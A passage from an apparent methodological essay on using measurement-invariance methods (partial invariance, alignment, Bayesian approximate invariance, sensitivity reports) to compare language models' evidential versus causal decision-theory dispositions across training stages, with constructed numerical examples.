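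Training in two opposite directions would help separate a changed disposition from side effects of training. Kimi's training rewarded defection. A matching run could score each attempt against an exact copy of itself, so that cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0. Suppose the EDT rate on the clinic item falls by 20 percentage points after training that rewards defection and rises by 16 after training that rewards cooperation. Half the difference between the two changes, 18 points, is the effect of the direction of training. Half their sum, −2 points, is the effect of training regardless of direction. If the rate on another item falls by 12 points in one run and 10 in the other, the effect of direction is only 1 point and the effect of training regardless of direction is −11. Answers to that item change mostly because the model was trained on games, whichever act the games reward, so the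 item shouldn't count as a measure of the disposition.

Prompts are an easier way to push a model in both directions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this with six model families and used propensities estimated on one benchmark to predict behaviour on other tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides further materials for the method, which uses system prompts to set the intended level of a propensity from −3 to +3. If a model's answers to an item don't change even under a strong instruction, the item is probably a poor measure. But a model whose answers do change as intended may only be good at role-playing, so prompts are better for screening items than for showing that training changed a disposition.

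### Evidence from internal states

Post-training can change how a model uses information it already has. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied how models' moral verdicts change with the wording used to describe the same event. They could decode the framing from a pretrained model's internal states, but this representation had no causal effect on the model's judgement. After instruction tuning, the same representation did affect the judgement, and its alignment with the judgement was 8.4 times as large at the same layer. In item response terms, this resembles a loading that rises from zero while the model's understanding of the case stays the same.

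The study by Hsu and colleagues supports a similar conclusion. It found that the organisation of psychological traits matched the human pattern in some instruction-tuned models but in none of the base models. Similarity in meaning between the questionnaire items explains little of the match, since adjusting for it lowered the average correlation across the 14 models only from 0.115 to 0.113.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of decision-theory items across training stages. An analysis of this kind could start with matched pairs, such as the scanner and coin-toss versions of the envelope item. Both versions have the same payoffs and causal structure, but the choice is evidence about the envelope only in the scanner version. If a probe can distinguish the two versions from the base model's internal states, the base model represents the feature that makes EDT and CDT recommend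 different choices, and a later change in its answers is less likely to come from learning to represent that feature.

Finding the feature would be weak evidence about the disposition, however, because a causal decision theorist knows that taking both boxes is bad news and takes them anyway. To learn how the model uses the feature, researchers would have to change it. They could add the difference between the scanner and coin-toss states to the model's internal states and measure how much the log-odds of the EDT answer shift on each item. If the same addition shifted the log-odds on the clinic, envelope and stag-hunt items in the same proportions before and after training, that would support equal loadings without requiring a large group of models. If it shifted them on the envelope item at both stages but on the clinic item only after instruction tuning, the meaning of the clinic item would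 have changed. Researchers would need to choose the size of the addition carefully, because a large one can push a model into states that never occur when it reads ordinary text.

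## What to do when invariance fails

What researchers can still compare after a failed invariance test depends on which parts of the questionnaire changed.

| What differs between stages | What to do | What remains comparable |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern of factors | Drop the common score | Single items, or types of item that form one factor at every stage |
| Many loadings | Make no comparison of averages or relations on the full scale | Which items belong together |
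| Many thresholds, but not the loadings | Report average θ only as a range, if at all | The spread of θ and its relations with other variables |
| A few loadings or thresholds | Free them and keep the rest equal | Average θ, if the other items are stable |

### When the factors or loadings differ

If the items form different factors at different stages, researchers can report each type of question separately. Suppose that between the instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained stages the EDT rate rises from 70% to 72% on predictor items and from 45% to 65% on items about copies, but falls from 50% to 40% on abstract questions. A total score that weighted the three types equally would rise by 4 points and would not show the large rise on items about copies or the fall on abstract questions.

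When loadings differ between stages, averages depend on which checkpoints are in the sample, because a changed loading can raise the EDT rate for some checkpoints and lower it for others. If only a few items have changed loadings, the researcher can free those loadings and compare the stages on the remaining items.

The number of such items can depend on the prompt. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* counts the items whose loadings differed significantly between pairs of models imitating people. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen 3.5 Plus differed on five items when the prompt contained demographic information, on three when it contained memories of the COVID pandemic, and on none when it contained both. Under the same three prompts, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4-Flash differed on 18, 23 and 23 items. A researcher should therefore check that the list of changed items is similar under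 several prompts before relying on it.

### Partial invariance

A partial invariance model keeps some items' parameters equal across stages and lets the rest differ. Researchers usually start from the scalar model, free the loading or threshold whose release would improve the fit most, refit, and repeat until the fit is acceptable. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to a 1989 article by Byrne and colleagues and gives the usual minimum as two items with equal loadings and intercepts. A few studies have found partial invariance insufficient for comparing averages, but a 2019 simulation by Pokropek and colleagues found that it works under various conditions.

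In the ten-item example, θ stays at 0 while the thresholds of three items fall by 1. The scalar model estimates that θ rises by about 0.3. Freeing one of the changed items lowers the estimate to 0.22, freeing a second lowers it to 0.13, and freeing the third lowers it to 0. The other seven items have an EDT rate of 50% before and after tuning, so rescoring the questionnaire on them also gives a difference of zero. With few models, however, the misfit may stop being significant after one or two items are freed, and a researcher who stopped there would report a rise that never happened.

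The method assumes that the items it keeps equal are stable. If the researcher mistakenly uses the three shifted items as anchors, the estimated rise in θ is 1, and the seven stable items appear to have moved away from EDT by the same amount. At the old thresholds, a rise of 1 would have taken the ten-item score from 45% to 78%, so the researcher would conclude that training had caused a large change in disposition and that faulty items had hidden most of it. Checking the fit would not reveal the mistake, because this model reproduces the answers as well as the true one does. Anchoring on one stable and one shifted item gives an estimated rise of 0.5, but the two anchors imply different rises, which a large enough sample would show.

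In *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis*, Van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues (2013) describe a case in which choosing anchors requires judgement. They asked 570 Dutch psychologists and 504 psychiatrists how willing they were to carry out an unpopular payment policy, using four items on a five-point scale. Equal loadings were acceptable, but equal intercepts were not. Psychiatrists scored lower on every item, by 0.19, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.32. The usual procedure frees the fourth item, which has the largest difference, and treats the gap on the other three as a real difference in willingness. But the fourth item might be the unbiased one, in which case the other three understate the difference.

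With three training stages, the procedure can also select different anchors for different pairs. If base and instruction-tuned checkpoints are compared using predictor items, but instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained checkpoints are compared using abstract questions, nobody can tell which training step changed the disposition more. Using only items that work the same way at all three stages avoids this problem, but may leave very few anchors.

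### The alignment method

Asparouhov and Muthén (2014), in *Multiple-Group Factor Analysis Alignment*, introduced a method that does not require the researcher to free items one at a time. It starts with the configural model, then chooses each stage's mean and variance of θ so that the loadings and intercepts differ as little as possible, which means minimising

F = Σᵢ Σₛ<ₜ wₛₜ [f(aᵢₛ − aᵢₜ) + f(dᵢₛ − dᵢₜ)]

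Here d is the intercept, s and t are two stages, and the weight w is larger for stages with more respondents. *Multiple Group Alignment for Exploratory and Structural Equation Models* (Asparouhov and Muthén, 2022) uses an f(x) that is approximately √|x|. One difference of 1 adds 1 to the total, while ten differences of 0.1 add 3.2. The method therefore tends to produce a few large differences rather than many small ones.

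When all the loadings are equal, the total is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the threshold changes. In the ten-item example, that sum is 3 if θ has not moved, 6.3 if it rose by 0.3, and 7 if it rose by 1. Alignment minimizes the total, so it correctly estimates the change in θ as 0. Alignment always fits as well as the configural model, so a good fit is not evidence that the estimated change in θ is right.

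Alignment fails when the truth is not the simplest description of the answers. If six of ten thresholds fall by 1, the sum is 6 for an unchanged θ and 4 for a rise of 1, so the method treats the six changed items as stable. But if the six thresholds fall by different amounts, from 0.5 to 2.0 in steps of 0.3, the sum is 6.6 for an unchanged θ and at least 7.4 for any alternative that makes a changed item look stable. Alignment then correctly finds that θ is unchanged, even though most items have changed. This helps explain why Asparouhov and Muthén found that alignment can work with half the parameters changed, although a common rule of thumb allows only 20%. For training stages, the worry is a single cause, such as a preference for answers that sound cooperative, that moves many items by similar amounts.

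Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, applied alignment to 17 civics questions that about 40,000 students in 14 countries answered in 1999 or 2009. After alignment, 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the loadings still differed significantly. The average, 22%, was below the 25% they consider safe, and simulations supported comparing the countries. Their earlier simulations gave satisfactory results with 60 groups of 1,000 respondents each. A study with 20 models per stage is far outside these conditions, so it would need its own simulations.

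### Bayesian approximate invariance

Bayesian approximate invariance assumes that item parameters are nearly equal across stages instead of requiring them to be exactly equal. The researcher places a normal prior with mean zero and a small variance on the difference between stages in each loading and threshold. A variance of 0.01, for example, means that about 95% of the differences should lie between −0.2 and 0.2. One way to choose the variance, which Leitgöb and colleagues describe, is to try several and prefer the smallest that still gives a good model fit.

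Approximate invariance suits a questionnaire on which training has shifted many items slightly in both directions. Van de Schoot and colleagues recommend it for that situation, and partial invariance when one or a few items have changed a lot. A few large changes in the same direction bias its estimates, because a normal prior pulls the largest differences towards the average. In the ten-item example, it wrongly estimates that θ rose by 0.3 and the three changed thresholds fell by only 0.7, just as holding the average threshold constant does. With a prior variance of 0.01, a fall of 0.7 is seven standard deviations from zero, so a check of the model should reveal the problem. With a variance of 0.25, the model would fit much better, but the estimated rise in θ would still be 0.3.

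The three methods can disagree even with perfectly measured answers. In these constructed cases, all ten items have equal loadings and the true change in θ is 0:

| What happens to the thresholds | Partial invariance | Alignment | Bayesian approximate invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fall by 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Six fall by 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Five fall by 0.2 and five rise by 0.2 | +0.2 or −0.2 | +0.2 or −0.2 | 0 |

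Agreement between partial invariance and alignment only weakly confirms a result, because both methods search for the largest group of items that moved together. All three methods give the wrong answer when six thresholds fall by 1, and only evidence from outside the questionnaire could reveal the error.

### Deleting items can narrow the construct

A simpler response is to delete the items that changed, but this makes sense only if the researcher has some evidence that the cause of the change is irrelevant. An item can change because of something irrelevant, such as a preference for the letter A, or because the disposition itself changed more in some situations than in others. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) criticises the standard tests because their results don't help explain why invariance fails.

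Suppose a short form has four items about predictors, four about copies and four about abstract principles. A researcher might delete the copy items because instruction tuning makes models more helpful, and the abstract ones because models start to defer to philosophers. The remaining four may pass every invariance test, but they measure only how a checkpoint responds to predictors. A checkpoint could learn to defect against its copies without any change in that score.

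In the Kimi experiment, a questionnaire with only predictor questions would have missed 17 of the 24 answers that moved from EDT to CDT. The missed answers would have included those to all three prisoner's dilemmas against a copy, the type of question closest to the games Kimi trained on.

Freeing an item is usually better than deleting it, because its answers still help to locate checkpoints within each stage. The researcher can also report scores from the stable items and the full questionnaire side by side. If the item must be deleted, the researcher should rename the score, for example from "leaning towards EDT" to "EDT answers in predictor problems".

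### A sensitivity report

When the estimated change depends on the anchors, publishing one estimate hides the most important uncertainty. A sensitivity report gives the estimate under every reasonable set of anchors and every response mode. In this constructed example, the researcher has compared instruction-tuned with reasoning-trained checkpoints on the twelve-item form. The figures are changes in average θ, in standard deviations at the instruction-tuned stage:

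| Items held equal | Letter probabilities | Short written answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four predictor items | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Four abstract questions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| None chosen (robust scaling) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All twelve items | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The last row assumes full invariance, which the researcher has already rejected, so it only shows what a naive analysis would have found. The other estimates run from 0.10 to 0.55. For an item with a loading of 1.5 that the average instruction-tuned checkpoint answers each way half the time, this means a rise of 4 to 20 percentage points in EDT answers. The direction is the same throughout, but the change is about three times as large when both checkpoints reason before answering. A fair summary is that reasoning training moved answers towards EDT, mostly in how the models deliberate, and that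 the size of the shift is uncertain by a factor of five.

The range of estimates does not include sampling error. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the confidence intervals together run from about −0.2 to 0.8, so under some of the choices the data are also compatible with no change. A comparison that includes base models could use only the plain-prompt modes, and its range could look narrower simply because it covers fewer modes.

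The researcher should choose the anchor sets, and give a reason for each, before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to leave out a set that gives an inconvenient result. Including every possible set would not solve the problem. In the ten-item example, the range would then run from 0 to 1, mostly because some sets consist entirely of changed items.

The sensitivity report should also cover option order. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reversed the order of the answer options in questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Only 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on a racism questionnaire stayed consistent, and only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's on a sexism questionnaire. Changing the punctuation at the end of the prompt had much less effect, and most models averaged at least 75% consistency. A report that varied only punctuation would therefore make the results look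 far more stable than they are.

### What a developer should publish

A developer comparing its own checkpoints usually has one lineage, which is too few to estimate loadings or test invariance. It could borrow loadings and thresholds from a public sample of open models, but would have to assume that they apply to its own. The most useful thing it can do is publish enough detail for other people to rescore the questionnaire:

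- the exact items, prompts and response modes, apart from a few items that it keeps private in case later models train on the published ones
- the number of EDT, CDT, other and unusable answers to each item at each stage, separately for each option order
- how the checkpoints descend from one another, and whether any of the training data discusses decision theory
- scores on capability questions about the same scenarios
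- which levels of invariance it tested, on which models, and how small a threshold change the test could have detected
- the anchor items, the reasons for choosing them, and the estimates under the alternatives

The counts for each item are the most important figures to publish. If a developer publishes only a rise from 45% to 55%, readers can't tell whether ten items moved a little or three moved a lot. With the counts, a reader who distrusts the clinic item can leave it out.

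Even full scalar invariance would not make two individual checkpoints with the same score equivalent. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, derived the expected difference between the latent values of two respondents who have the same total score but belong to different groups:

difference = κ(1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁)C

Here κ is the difference between the groups' average θ, and ω₁ and ω₂ are the shares of score variation that reflect θ in each group. C is the score's distance above the first group's average, in units of θ. Suppose a score is one unit above the base average, κ is 0.5, and ω is 0.5 for base models and 0.8 for reasoning-trained ones. A reasoning-trained checkpoint's expected disposition is 0.4 higher than that of a base checkpoint with the same score, because its score is more reliable and its group leans further towards EDT. Sočan notes that the effect is small when both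 values of ω are high and similar, so a developer should also publish the ω values if it can get them from a larger sample.

### Whether invariance is necessary

Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues maintain in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that comparisons across groups or time points are meaningful only if measurement invariance holds. Sühr and colleagues treat invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between people and language models. Other researchers consider this requirement too strict, or even misguided. Their arguments come mostly from surveys that compare countries, and some apply better to training stages than others do.

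Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* that scales with fixed end points are a main cause of failed tests. When a country's average is close to the end of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, which weakens the correlations between items even if everyone understands them the same way.

The same thing could happen when a base model is compared with a reasoning-trained one. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0 at both stages, increasing θ from 0 to 0.5 raises the EDT rate from 50% to 68%, but increasing it from 2 to 2.5 raises the rate only from 95% to 98%. If base checkpoints cluster around 0 and reasoning-trained ones around 2, the item's loading in a factor analysis of the raw rates will be much lower after training, even though the item has not changed.

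*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023), a reply to the critics, points out that factor models for ordered categories can already handle such scales. For checkpoints, log-odds serve the same purpose, because θ has the same effect on them everywhere on the scale. The critics' rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), objects especially to the mainstream form of factor analysis. The criticism is therefore a good reason not to test invariance on raw percentages, but a much weaker reason not to use an item response model. It still partly applies if the reasoning-trained checkpoints answer unanimously, because the log-odds are then too poorly determined to estimate the loadings.

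*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) describes another of the critics' arguments. Welzel and colleagues contend that country averages cancel most of the error in individual answers, and with it the problem of non-invariance. Averaging over many samples and checkpoints removes random error, so it would give a more precise estimate of the misleading 11-point rise in the ten-item example. It would not remove the rise, because the three thresholds moved in the same direction for every checkpoint.

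Welzel and colleagues prefer to judge a questionnaire by how well its scores relate to other variables in the way theory predicts. For decision theory, one such variable might be how often a checkpoint gives up tokens to help its copy. Suppose the EDT score correlates with this behaviour at 0.6 among both base and reasoning-trained models. That would be good evidence that the score is meaningful at each stage. However, adding 11 points to every reasoning-trained score would leave both correlations at 0.6, so the correlations can't show that the two groups' average scores are comparable.

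A stricter check is whether the same score goes with the same behaviour at both stages. If base checkpoints with a score of 55% help their copies in 40% of trials and reasoning-trained checkpoints with that score help in 20%, the questionnaire may be measuring something different at each stage. So may the behavioural test, since a base model might give up tokens only because it is continuing a pattern in the prompt. Meuleman and colleagues make the general objection that validation against other variables itself assumes comparability. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) take a milder position in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. According to Bratt, they regard factor analysis as a crucial tool but not the only one. Using both factor analysis and behavioural evidence seems sensible for checkpoints, particularly as researchers can set up the behavioural test themselves.

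Robitzsch and Lüdtke deny that valid group comparisons require invariance. Bratt quotes their view that invariance tests should not replace "the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence". One argument for this position is that when items change by different amounts, there is no single true difference to recover. The researcher has to decide how to combine the changes, and partial invariance, alignment and an ordinary average are different ways of doing so. In the table of constructed cases, the same answers can yield a change of 0 or 0.3 depending on the method.

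If the decision is unavoidable, one option is to define the score in advance as the average over a fixed set of items. Psychometricians call this a formative measure, because the items make up the quantity instead of reflecting a hidden cause. Bratt gives the example of total alcohol consumption, where adding up units of beer, wine and spirits makes sense even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine. Under this definition, the ten-item score rises by 11 points regardless of the result of any invariance test. Leaving out the three items that changed would answer a different question.

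A formative EDT score would be useful to someone who cares about a particular set of decisions, such as those a scheduling program faces when dealing with its own copies. But the choice of set needs a justification. If six of the ten items, rather than three, had involved helping, the same training would have raised the score by 21.5 points. Existing questionnaires contain whatever mixture of puzzles interested their writers, so their totals don't correspond to any natural set of decisions. Meuleman and colleagues similarly criticize Welzel and colleagues for giving too little theoretical reason to treat values as formative.

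Bratt tested how much the choice matters, using answers about social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 European countries. Simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores that allowed for differences in how the items worked across countries. This is encouraging for descriptive comparisons, but Bratt stresses that the result depends on the data and that simple averages can make confidence intervals too narrow.

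The fixed-set approach works better for comparing instruction-tuned with reasoning-trained models than for comparing either with a base model. Suppose the average EDT rate rises from 50% in base models to 70% after reasoning training. Whatever the reason, it is true that the EDT rate on these ten questions rose by 20 points. But if the base models were choosing at random, the score should be reported with a capability result. The claim that reasoning training moved the model towards EDT is about the model's disposition, so it still requires stable anchors or evidence from the model's choices.
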